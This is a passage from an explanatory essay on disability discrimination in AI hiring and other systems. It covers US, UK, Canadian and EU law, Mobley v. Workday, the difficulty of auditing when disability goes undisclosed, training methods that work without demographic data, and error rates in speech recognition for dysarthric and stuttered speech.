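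The separate rule bars tests that "screen out or tend to screen out" even one disabled person. Unlike the duty to accommodate, it doesn't contain the word "known", so Ana could rely on it even if she hadn't told the employer that she was blind. To defend the test, the employer must show that it relates to the job and serves a business necessity and, according to the text on govinfo, that no reasonable accommodation would enable the person to perform as required. That last condition is the hardest for Trewin's employer to meet because, even if knowledge of the field is essential to the job, Ana could show hers on an accessible version of the test.

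A British adjustment claim starts with Ana's disadvantage and considers what the employer should have done about it, while the American rule starts with the test and requires the employer to defend it. In both countries, one rejected applicant can be enough for a claim.

In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA in employment, explained how the law applies to hiring software. According to the news item *EEOC Issues First Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Use by Employers* (2022), the agency had three main concerns: employers with no process for providing accommodations, software that screens out people who could do the job, and software that leads applicants to reveal medical conditions. The Justice Department issued its own guidance at the same time and told employers to consider how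 a tool could affect different disabilities, which they can't do if they treat disability as a single category.

Neither agency's advice could add to the statute, but the EEOC's is now hard to find. *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025) reported that the EEOC took down its AI documents in January 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies. A page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" stayed online, but the National Law Review found little on it beyond broken links and a video.

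In September 2025 the EEOC also told staff to close all investigations of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. A delivery driver whose complaint the agency had stopped investigating sued, and a federal court dismissed her lawsuit that November. Disparate impact remains unlawful, but applicants now have to bring such cases themselves.

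### A disability claim against a hiring platform

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case of this kind, Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and other applicants allege discrimination based on race, age, sex and disability. Workday denies this, and told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are "not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as disability.

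The disability claim of another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, shows how much harder it is to identify a barrier inside a model than on a web page. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim by Hughes, who has asthma and has had cancer, because it contained "no factual allegations" about how the software discriminates against people with physical disabilities. Later that month Hughes submitted a new version, alleging that the software uses data such as gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin allowed this claim to continue in June, but she decided only that Hughes had permission to add the new allegations. No court has yet found that the software uses such data.

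Workday's statement doesn't fully answer Hughes's allegation, because a model with no record of her cancer could still mark her down for a gap in employment. But Hughes has to show that it did, and she sees only that employers rejected her, whereas Ana can point to a chart that her screen reader failed to read.

The plaintiffs have also had trouble getting statistical evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the data from its bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, finding that it didn't control them. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to run bias tests under a lawyer's direction so that the results stay privileged. If companies follow this advice, applicants could lose access to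 comparisons that might reveal a pattern.

The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of large groups of applicants, including disabled ones. Workday opposed this in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and configure the three disputed features differently. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

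Disabled applicants may find it especially hard to sue as a class. A gap in employment might count against Hughes, while a blind applicant might have an unbroken career but struggle with an online form. Each could have a good individual claim without sharing a barrier. The variety that makes a single selection rate for disabled people less informative could therefore also weaken a group lawsuit.

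The case still matters for individual barriers because it may settle whether a software vendor is responsible for them. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Applicants might have to challenge the same fault thousands of times if only employers are liable, whereas one successful claim could lead to a correction for everyone if the vendor is liable too. Lin has allowed claims under California law to proceed on the basis that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring. British law may also allow such claims, since it extends liability to anyone who causes or induces another organisation to discriminate.

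### Canada's standard for accessible AI

Canada has tried to turn the barrier approach into instructions that organisations can follow before anyone complains. In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2). Treviranus chaired the committee behind it. It is the first national standard in Canada devoted to accessible AI, according to the agency's announcement, *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*.

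Its central idea is "statistical discrimination", which it defines as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average in the data. (Economists use the term to mean judging a person by the average of their group.) The committee argues that developers can't solve this problem by including disabled people in proportion to their numbers, because many would still be outliers. It therefore concludes that organisations shouldn't subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative.

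An alternative counts as equivalent only if it is as available, timely, cheap and convenient for the disabled person. It must include the option of having a human with expertise in disabled people's needs make or supervise the decision. For example, some exam software watches candidates through a camera and may track their eye movements, so a blind candidate must be able to ask for a human invigilator without penalty. On Binns and Kirkham's reading, British law probably doesn't require this much of services that depend on AI.

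Other requirements cover the whole life of a system. An organisation that follows the standard must:

- announce in accessible formats that it intends to use an AI system;
- pay disabled people or their organisations to test the system before use;
- have neutral experts check it for accessibility and equity before buying it;
- report performance separately for disabled people;
- keep a public register of harms, barriers and contested decisions;
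- stop using the system if it ceases to meet the criteria, until someone fixes the problem.

The standard also says that a lack of "quantifiable certainty" is no reason to delay protection when there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Most significance tests start from the presumption that a system is fair, and this rule reverses it. If Trewin's employer had followed these rules, disabled testers could have found the unlabelled charts before any applicant saw them.

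The standard still uses group figures. It requires separate results for disabled people and calls for systems to perform "comparably" for them, but it doesn't specify how many people to include in the comparison or how large a difference is acceptable. The committee explains that precise specifications couldn't reflect the diversity of disabled people or keep up with AI, and it leaves technical detail to later guidance. Two organisations could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to comply.

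Compliance is also voluntary. Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce its standards itself, but it can recommend them to the responsible minister, who could base regulations on them.

### Objections to relying on individual barriers

The most serious practical objection is that the person facing the barrier usually has to do the work of removing it. Binns and Kirkham regard British disability law as strong as written but poorly enforced, because it depends on individuals bringing cases. Legal representation is scarce. In employment tribunals each side normally pays its own costs, but someone who sues a service provider and loses may have to pay the provider's costs as well. Even tribunals sometimes fail to make adjustments for disabled people who appear before them. Binns and Kirkham conclude that in practice only a minority of disabled people can use the law, and only with great persistence.

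Duties that apply before anyone complains reduce this burden. Service providers in Britain already have an anticipatory duty, and public bodies must also consider how to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. Extending the anticipatory duty to recruitment would require the employer in Trewin's example to check its test for screen-reader problems whether or not Ana applied. Binns and Kirkham also see data protection law as a way to obtain information and challenge decisions where equality law falls short. But someone still has to enforce the duties under either law.

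Disclosure is a second difficulty. Ana can't get an adjustment from an employer that doesn't know she needs one, but telling the employer exposes her to prejudice. The Inclusive Design Research Centre describes this as a trade-off between getting support and risking misuse of the information. An employer can often avoid the trade-off by changing the test for everyone. If nobody's response time counts, Ana doesn't need to disclose her disability. The Canadian standard instead has organisations offer an alternative process to clients, employees and others affected, whether or not they are disabled. That works best if many people use it, because if nearly everyone who asks for a human decision is disabled, Ana's request reveals her disability.

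Some adjustments can't be made for everyone. The applicant who types by eye movement might need three hours for the test, and an employer may not want to give everyone that long, so that applicant will have to ask for the extra time.

Buyers can't tell from a record of individual adjustments which of two products is better. If one vendor has 40 entries in a register of barriers and another has five, the first may have worse software, more users or an easier way to report problems. An impact ratio is at least defined the same way for both vendors. Buyers could compare the products more usefully by having the same disabled testers try both on the same tasks, and recording who finishes, how long they take and whether they need help. The Canadian requirement for neutral checks before purchase could produce such results if the checkers agreed on common tasks, though no panel of testers could include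 every kind of impairment.

Finally, people can report only the barriers they notice. Ana knows that she couldn't read the charts, but she may never learn that the scoring formula penalised her time. Prejudice can be even harder to see. If recruiters pass over applicants who mention a disability, each rejection may look reasonable. Only a comparison across many applications, like the field study of cover letters that Trewin cites, will reveal the pattern. An employer therefore has reason to collect figures before anyone complains, and to keep looking for barriers even if those figures look fair.

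### How to tell whether removing barriers works

Britain's experience doesn't settle whether removing barriers makes outcomes more equal. Britain has had disability discrimination law for longer than most countries, yet in 2024–25 the employment rate of disabled people was still about 27 percentage points below that of non-disabled people. If organisations often ignore the law, that gap is weak evidence of what happens when they follow it. The gap also reflects differences in health, age and education that no hiring test could remove.

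A trial could give a clearer answer. If many employers use the same online test, researchers could randomly assign some employers to an accessible version and compare the results of assistive-technology users under each version. They would need to make the same comparison for other applicants, because dropping the time penalty might raise everyone's score equally and leave the gap between the two groups unchanged.

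The size of the trial would depend on which outcome it measures. The unreadable charts lowered Ana's score by 18 percentage points. If that loss were typical and scores usually varied by about 15 points from person to person, a trial with about 12 assistive-technology users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Interviews are rare, so a trial that measured them would have to be much larger. To detect a rise from no interviews to the general rate of 2%, the researchers would need about 400 assistive-technology users per version. At five such users per thousand applicants, the two versions together would require 160,000 applicants, or 160 employers with pools like Trewin's.

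Researchers would therefore probably learn quickly whether an accessible test measures knowledge better, and much later whether it gets anyone a job. They should follow both outcomes, because a more accurate score doesn't guarantee a job. Ana's score could rise to 90% and she could still lose the job at a video interview that marks her down for not looking at the camera.

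## Whether fairness can be checked when disability is not disclosed

A trial like that would work only if participants said whether they use assistive technology, and most group comparisons also depend on disclosure. In Trewin's example, the auditor knows that 50 of the 1,000 applicants are disabled, but a real employer usually knows only which applicants disclosed a disability. Those applicants may differ from the disabled applicants who did not.

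### Why the labels are missing

The law accounts for some of the gap. Before making a job offer, a US employer may ask whether an applicant can do particular tasks, but the ADA bars it from asking whether the person is disabled. Section 60 of Britain's Equality Act restricts health questions in a similar way, with an exception for monitoring diversity. Many companies invite applicants to state their disability status on a form separate from the CV.

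Even where employers can ask about disability, many people don't disclose it. The figures below compare what staff say in a survey with what their employer has on file.

| Workforce | Staff survey | Employer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Australian public service, 2025 | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| NHS in England, 2021 | 23.2% | 3.7% |
| RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, latest report | 27.1% | 9.9% |

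The Australian Public Service Commission's *Appendix 2 ꟷ State of the Service additional data* gives the Australian figures. For the NHS as a whole, *Workforce Disability Equality Standard WDES 2021* gives the survey figure and HSJ Jobs' *Disabled staff nearly twice as likely to face performance management* gives the other. The last row is from RDaSH's *Workforce disability equality standard (WDES) annual report 2025*. Its survey figure covers any long-term condition or illness, which is broader than disability, so the Australian row is the better guide to non-disclosure. In the Australian survey, 45.2% of disabled respondents said they had disclosed their disability in their agency's personnel system, 33.6% said they hadn't and 21.2% weren't sure.

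Whether an employer has met its disability target can depend on which data source is used. The Australian Public Service wanted disabled people to make up 7% of its staff by 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Employment of people with disability*. The service is short of that target according to its personnel records, but well above it according to its own survey.

Among the Australian staff who hadn't told their agency about their disability, 38.7% were worried about discrimination. More of them saw no reason for or benefit in sharing the information (45.9%) or needed no adjustments (41.5%), and 27% said nobody had ever asked.

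People who don't regard themselves as disabled may be missing from both columns of the table. The law covers conditions that many people wouldn't call disabilities, such as severe eczema. In the same Australian survey, 10.8% of staff considered themselves neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, dyslexia and similar conditions, and another 11.2% answered "maybe". Some of them would probably tick "no" on a disability form, and an auditor couldn't tell them apart from people without any impairment.

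### What disclosure can cost

The fear of discrimination has some basis. In *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, a field study that Trewin cites, Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018) applied for 6,016 accounting jobs and disclosed a disability in two-thirds of the cover letters. Those letters drew 26% fewer expressions of interest from employers than the others did. In an audit, this would be an impact ratio of 0.74.

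Even experienced applicants were 34% less likely to get a response if they disclosed a disability than equally experienced applicants who didn't, according to Rutgers University, where some of the researchers work. Ameri and colleagues also found the gap concentrated among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA doesn't cover. This may mean the law deters discrimination, although small firms differ from large ones in other ways.

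A language model that screens applicants can also penalise disclosure. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked GPT-4o mini and four small open-weight models to choose one of three candidates for a job. The candidates in each set had the same name, gender and race, and the prompt stated that their qualifications and experience were similar. One candidate reported a past or present disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. The researchers used 320 first names, 16 occupations and three wordings of the request, and randomised the order of candidates, for a total of about 102,000 samples.

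All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, and no occupation showed a balanced result, so declining to answer did not protect candidates. Llama 3.2 and Mistral ranked candidates who declined above those who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini ranked them below. In one explanation, Mistral's output described the chosen candidate as having built a career "without needing accommodations" and inferred that he might be more confident.

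The design probably exaggerates the effect on real hiring. When candidates are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide every choice, whereas real applicants differ in ways that might outweigh it. The models are also small and date from 2024. But the experiment does show that these models used an answer that is irrelevant to the job, and employers can prevent this by not giving the model the form.

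### How selective disclosure distorts a gap

Ameri and colleagues decided at random which letters would disclose a disability, so the two sets of applicants were alike in every other way, but real applicants decide for themselves whether to disclose. The larger version of Trewin's example has 5,000 disabled applicants and 95,000 others. Suppose 80 of the disabled applicants (1.6%) and 1,900 of the others (2%) get an interview, so the true impact ratio is 0.8. Only 2,000 of the disabled applicants disclose, and the auditor counts the other 3,000 as non-disabled.

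| Who discloses | Interviews, 2,000 who disclose | Interviews, 3,000 who don't | Measured impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with strong applications | 50 | 30 | 1.27 |
| A random selection | 32 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Mostly people who face the worst barriers | 10 | 70 | 0.25 |

The system treats disabled people equally badly in all three rows, but in the top one they appear to have an advantage. The error in the disabled selection rate is

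$$r_{\text{disclosed}} - r_D = (1-q)\,(r_{\text{disclosed}} - r_{\text{undisclosed}})$$

where $r_D$ is the true rate for all disabled applicants and $q$ is the share of them who disclose. In the top row, it is 0.6 × (2.5% − 1.0%), or 0.9 percentage points. The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger sample leaves the error as it is. The confidence interval around the wrong figure just gets narrower.

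An auditor can seldom tell which row applies. Many Australian staff did not disclose their disability because they needed no adjustments. This suggests the bottom row, since those who did disclose would then face more barriers than those who did not. But staff who stayed silent for fear of discrimination may have the most stigmatised conditions, which would push the error in the other direction.

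The NHS figures are just as hard to interpret. In 2021, 1.5% of medical and dental staff had declared a disability, compared with 4.3% of non-clinical staff, and HSJ Jobs reports that declaration rates fell as pay rose. Senior staff may be healthier, or they may have more to lose by declaring. The finding that disabled staff are nearly twice as likely to face performance management is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It is based on the small minority who had declared, and some of them may have done so only when a manager began to question their work.

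If the people making decisions can see who disclosed, the measured gap will also include any penalty for disclosure. An audit based on voluntary answers can therefore fail to separate the barriers disabled people face from the differences between those who disclose and those who don't, and from the employer's reaction to being told.

### An audit law that leaves disability out

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York requires selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but nothing on disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the omission of disability, age and pregnancy partly to industry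 lobbying.

The rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could still work out the ratio.

In the city's own worked example, this exemption would let the auditor omit the only impact ratio below 0.8. Of the 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789. There is a statistical case for omitting it, because selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90.

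If the city added disability on the same terms, Trewin's 50 disabled applicants would be 5% of the data and the auditor would have to include them. But if fewer than 20 of the 50 disclosed their disability, the group would drop below 2%. The five assistive-technology users would be below 2% even if all of them disclosed.

Missing answers already weaken the audits of sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits and found that 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. They calculated how far the results could move if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group:

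$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants known to be in the group, $s$ is how many of them the tool selected, and $x$ is the number whose group is unknown. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants whose group is unknown were spread across groups like the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

Bounds like these would be very wide for disability. In the top row of the table above, 2,000 people disclosed a disability and 50 of them got interviews. Suppose the 3,000 disabled people who didn't disclose are among 10,000 applicants who left the question blank, and that 200 of those 10,000 got interviews. Even an auditor who knew that 3,000 of them were disabled could conclude only that the selection rate for all disabled applicants was between 1% and 5%, compared with about 2% for applicants overall.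 Even that range would be unreliable if some disabled people had ticked "no".

Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the study could not determine how many of the rest were breaking it. PwC (2026) published an audit in May that drew on 95,715 application records, but the race results covered only 83,358 of them. The audit contained no disability figures, which the law does not require.

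### European limits on disability data

In Europe, an employer that wants to check for disability bias needs a legal basis for holding the data. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Under the regulation's preamble, reproduced in *GDPR Recitals*, health data includes information on a disability. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because applicants may feel unable to refuse a prospective employer.

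The EU's AI Act contains a separate exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. An employer that buys recruitment software can now rely on it too, if the processing is "strictly necessary" and the employer meets six conditions:

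- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data;
- the employer controls and documents who has access;
- no other party receives the data or has access to them;
- the employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
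- its records explain why it needed the data.

European data protection authorities had asked for a narrow exception of this kind in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

These conditions protect applicants but make disability audits harder. Auditing small subgroups requires data from many employers, and the ban on access by other parties seems to rule out a shared file of individual records. Employers could exchange anonymous totals, but people in a group as small as five screen-reader users could eventually be identified. Deleting the data also makes it difficult to check a year later whether a correction lasted. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in the systems it newly covers, and it cannot compel anyone to disclose a disability.

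Binns and Kirkham point out that, outside audits, data protection law may restrict the use of disability status in an automated decision where equality law might in practice require it. For example, a scoring system could allow extra time for Ana's screen reader only if it had a record that she uses one.

### Ignoring disability or inferring it

An employer could avoid collecting disability data and keep any mention of disability away from the model. That would remove the penalty that Kamruzzaman and Kim measured, but not the penalty for Ana's slow test, which never depended on any mention of her blindness. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, make the general point that other data still reveal a disability after an employer removes the label. Without disability data, the employer would also have no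 way to measure the remaining penalty.

Auditors sometimes estimate missing race data from names and addresses. For disability they would need other signals, and classification errors would heavily distort the result because most applicants aren't disabled. If software correctly classified 90% of disabled people and 90% of everyone else, it would flag 45 of the 50 disabled applicants in Trewin's pool and 95 of the 950 others, so about two-thirds of the flagged group would not be disabled. If disabled applicants had half the chance of an interview that other applicants had, the expected impact ratio for the flagged group would be 0.84, which would pass the usual threshold even though the true ratio was 0.5.

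Accuracy of 90% is also optimistic, since diabetes, dyslexia and deafness share no single signal. If the software relied on slow test times, it would find people like Ana and miss most of the others. The audit would then mainly show that the model marks down slow answers, which the employer could learn by reading the scoring formula.

Inferring a characteristic can also expose people who chose not to disclose it. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomašev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) discusses this danger for queer communities, and describes sexual orientation and gender identity as often missing from data, unknown, or impossible to measure. Software that claims to detect them threatens people's privacy and safety, and treats identity as something an outsider can read from a face or a profile. The paper calls for fairness methods that don't depend on observing such characteristics,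 and for queer people to be involved in developing them.

Much of this applies to disability, particularly to mental illness and other stigmatized conditions that people can hide. But many barriers depend on how a person carries out a task, so an auditor can study screen-reader use or keyboard navigation without finding out who has which condition. This kind of approach is less often available for sexual orientation.

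### Test panels and invented applicants

Disabled people who volunteer to test a system supply the missing label. They aren't applying for a job, so they risk less by disclosing and are more likely to consent freely. They may be more confident or more skilled with technology than disabled applicants in general, so their results can't provide a selection rate for all disabled applicants. That matters less for finding faults such as Ana's unreadable charts.

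What a panel can find depends on who is recruited. If one disabled applicant in ten uses assistive technology, a random panel of 30 disabled people has a 96% chance of including at least one user. The chance falls to 26% for a way of working that only one in a hundred uses. Organisers should therefore recruit for particular ways of working, such as typing by eye movement, and say which ones they left out.

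A panel is poorly suited to detecting prejudice against people who disclose. Invented applications like those of Ameri and colleagues work better, because the researcher assigns the disability at random and no real person has to reveal a disability. They show how an employer or model reacts to a disclosure, but not what happens to real disabled people who don't disclose and struggle with the test.

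### Training for the worst-served group

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues try to protect minorities without identifying them. They point out that a model trained for low average error may work badly for a small group, so some of its members stop using the product and the next model has even less data about them. Their training method instead aims to keep errors low for whichever group is served worst, assuming only that the group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population.

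In a simplified form, the method minimises

$$\max_{G:\ |G| \ge \alpha n}\ \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on person $i$ and $n$ is the number of people. The maximum is the average error of the $\alpha n$ people for whom the model does worst. No group of that size or larger can have a higher average. Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother weighting of the errors with the same minimum share. In an experiment with a text autocomplete tool, their method made minority users more satisfied.

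The minimum share is a serious limit for disability. With $\alpha$ at 20%, training on Trewin's 1,000 applicants concentrates on the 200 with the largest errors. The five assistive-technology users could have an average error up to 40 times that of the 200 as a whole, and the guarantee would still hold. Protecting them requires an $\alpha$ of 0.5%, but training would then depend on the five worst-predicted people in the data, whose errors might be large because someone mistyped their records.

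Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) address that weakness in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. A second model identifies types of people on whom the first one errs, and training gives those people more weight. Random mistakes have little effect because they form no pattern, but the method can miss a single applicant who types by eye movement for the same reason. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives more weight to the examples that an initial model got wrong, but the researchers chose its settings using a smaller data set with group labels, so the method still relied on some people disclosing their group.

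All these methods measure error against the recorded answer. If past recruiters rejected screen-reader users and the model learns to predict their decisions, it will predict rejection for Ana, and that prediction will count as correct. The model's error on her case will be close to zero, so the training will give her no extra weight. The methods are better suited to tasks such as speech recognition, where developers can establish what a person said. An auditor also can't use them to find out how disabled people fare once the model is in use.

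### A test of the workarounds

A study could test how reliable these methods are by comparing their results with trustworthy disability data. A statistics agency or university could confidentially ask job applicants at many employers what difficulties they have with everyday activities and what equipment they use. It would then link these responses to each person's disability answer on the employer's form and to whether they were hired. Employers would never see the confidential responses. Asking about difficulties instead of "disability" would also identify people who don't regard themselves as disabled.

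The researchers would then apply each workaround without the confidential data and compare its results with that data. Voluntary disclosure would be usable if its error were similar in size and direction across employers, because auditors could then correct for it. Inference would have to recover the true impact ratio for particular subgroups as well as for disabled people overall. Test panels would have to find barriers that account for the gaps in the confidential data. Training without labels would have to reduce errors for groups as small as the assistive-technology users, measured against answers that don't come from past recruiters. The study would need thousands of disabled applicants, and enough of the people who don't normally disclose a disability would have to trust whoever ran it.

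## Whether unusual data lead to worse predictions

An auditor with complete disability records would still have to find out why a model makes more mistakes about some disabled people than about others. One common explanation is that the people it makes more mistakes about have unusual data. For example, Ana's time of 70 minutes on Trewin's test is far from most applicants' times, and a model learns mainly from what most applicants do.

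### How training neglects rare cases

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it until its average error on the training data is as low as they can get it:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on person $i$, and $n$ is the number of people. If the model is wrong for half the members of a group that makes up 1% of the data, those mistakes add only half a percentage point to the average. If the error rate for everyone else is 4%, the overall rate is 4.46%, so a developer has little reason to look further.

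Training can leave the group's errors in place even when a change to the model would remove all of them. If that change raised everyone else's error rate by 0.6 points, the average error rate would rise slightly, so training would not make the change. This conflict arises only when one model can't fit both groups well. A large model can often learn a rare pattern without losing the common one, provided the data contain enough examples of the rare one.

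Sometimes the examples are missing because someone deleted them. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, argues that when developers "clean" data by removing outliers as noise, they often remove disabled people's data. Maitreya Shah, a blind lawyer and researcher, makes a similar point in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*. Neither gives a figure for how often this happens, but it could result from a common rule that discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If Trewin's applicants took 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of nine minutes, the rule would discard every time above 67 minutes, including Ana's.

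A pattern that holds for most people can also be wrong for a few. Suppose nine out of ten applicants who take 70 minutes know little about the field, and the tenth knows plenty but uses a screen reader. The best prediction from time alone is that a 70-minute applicant knows little, and it will be wrong about the tenth person however many records the model learns from. To correct the error, the developer would need other information, such as what equipment each applicant used.

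### Cases outside the laboratory

Trewin and colleagues describe slow response times as a risk in hiring but don't measure the effect. Slow work has already cost some disabled people income, however. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) cites research on people who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Platforms rejected some disabled workers because they worked more slowly than average or couldn't pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Speed is a common way to detect spammers on these platforms, so honest workers who were slow were rejected too.

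Developers mostly train object recognition models on pictures taken by sighted people. Guo and colleagues report that error rates often rise on pictures taken by blind people, which are more likely to be blurred, badly lit or poorly framed.

Anomaly detectors are a special case because their purpose is to find unusual data. If exam software flags the most unusual 1% of 10,000 candidates, it flags 100 people even if nobody cheated. The Inclusive Design Research Centre warns that systems trained on typical bodies and behaviour may treat patterns related to disability as suspicious or fraudulent. Participants at a workshop described by Trewin and colleagues pointed out that a person with an altered gait may have a prosthetic leg rather than a hidden weapon, and that a man pacing and muttering in an airport may be autistic or afraid of flying. The behaviour in both examples is rare, but it would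 be a mistake to treat that as evidence of danger.

Credit scoring could go wrong less obviously if a lender found that people who use capital letters correctly on an application form are more likely to repay, and added capitalisation to its model. Capitalisation might reflect care for most applicants, but a dyslexic applicant's mistakes might reflect dyslexia, and the model would then underestimate how likely that person is to repay. A lender could check whether this happens by comparing dyslexic borrowers' predicted and actual repayments.

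### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

The best-known example of an outlier in this field comes from Treviranus, and later retellings have changed it. Her 2017 article describes a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and follows a path that can seem erratic. At intersections, a well-meaning stranger may grab his chair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus predicted that automated vehicles were unlikely to interpret his movements any better than such strangers do. The article reports no test of a driving model, though it announces a competition that would test machine learning systems on unusual cases.

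In an October 2018 blog post, which Whittaker and colleagues quote, Treviranus describes testing several models designed to guide autonomous vehicles. She showed them footage of a friend who moves this way, and "they all chose to run her over". She was told that the models were immature and couldn't yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When she came back to test the improved versions, they "ran her over with greater confidence". She presumed that they had learned from the average wheelchair user and predicted that her friend would go the other way.

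That guess is plausible. Suppose a simple model starts with no information about whether wheelchairs travel in the direction they face. After ten recordings in which they all do, the Bayesian estimate of the chance that the next one will too is about 92%. After 1,000 such recordings, it is 99.9%. More footage of typical wheelchair users would raise the estimate further without correcting the model's prediction about Treviranus's friend.

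But the quoted account doesn't name the models or give the number of recordings, an error rate or a confidence score. It also doesn't report how the same models handled wheelchair users moving forwards, so it is unclear whether the backward movement caused the failure. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the test anecdotal evidence and says the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. If so, the fault lay in detection, and the friend's direction of travel may have contributed little. The friend is a man in the 2017 account and a woman in the 2018 one, so the two may concern different people. The similar story from Trewin and colleagues' workshop is probably not independent evidence either, because Treviranus co-wrote that paper.

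A fatal crash is firmer evidence that a classifier can fail on an unusual road user. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the investigation that Whittaker and colleagues describe, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then repeatedly switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It also couldn't recognise pedestrians outside crossings, so the bicycle may not have been the main problem.

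### Error rates for stuttering and dysarthria

Speech recognition has much better measurements. Researchers usually report the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of wrong words in the transcript, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number added and $N$ the number of words in the correct version.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) ran 11 openly available models on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. It scored each transcript twice, against the speaker's intended words and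 against a verbatim record that included every repetition.

| Speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | below 5% | Alsayegh and Masood, citing earlier work |
| Mild dysarthria, two speakers | about 1% to 2% in the leading services | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Severe dysarthria, four speakers | above 51% in all eight services | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Stuttering, intended words | 13.9% to 72.8%, depending on the model | Toyin and colleagues |
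| Stuttering, verbatim | 17.2% to 66.0%, depending on the model | Toyin and colleagues |

A single average for people with dysarthria would describe neither the mild nor the severe group. Errors can also rise steeply among milder cases. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) used 11,218 recordings that human raters had scored for severity from 1 to 7, and in every model errors rose most sharply between scores of 2 and 3.

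Some of the error is specific to particular systems. GPT-4o sometimes switched into another language when transcribing severely dysarthric speech. Instructing it to transcribe word for word mostly stopped this and cut its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found that, as severity rose, performance fell fastest in models that rely heavily on clearly articulated sounds and slowest in models that use a language model to work out likely words. Alsayegh and Masood found no such advantage for commercial services built on language models when dysarthria was severe. The services they tested include models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

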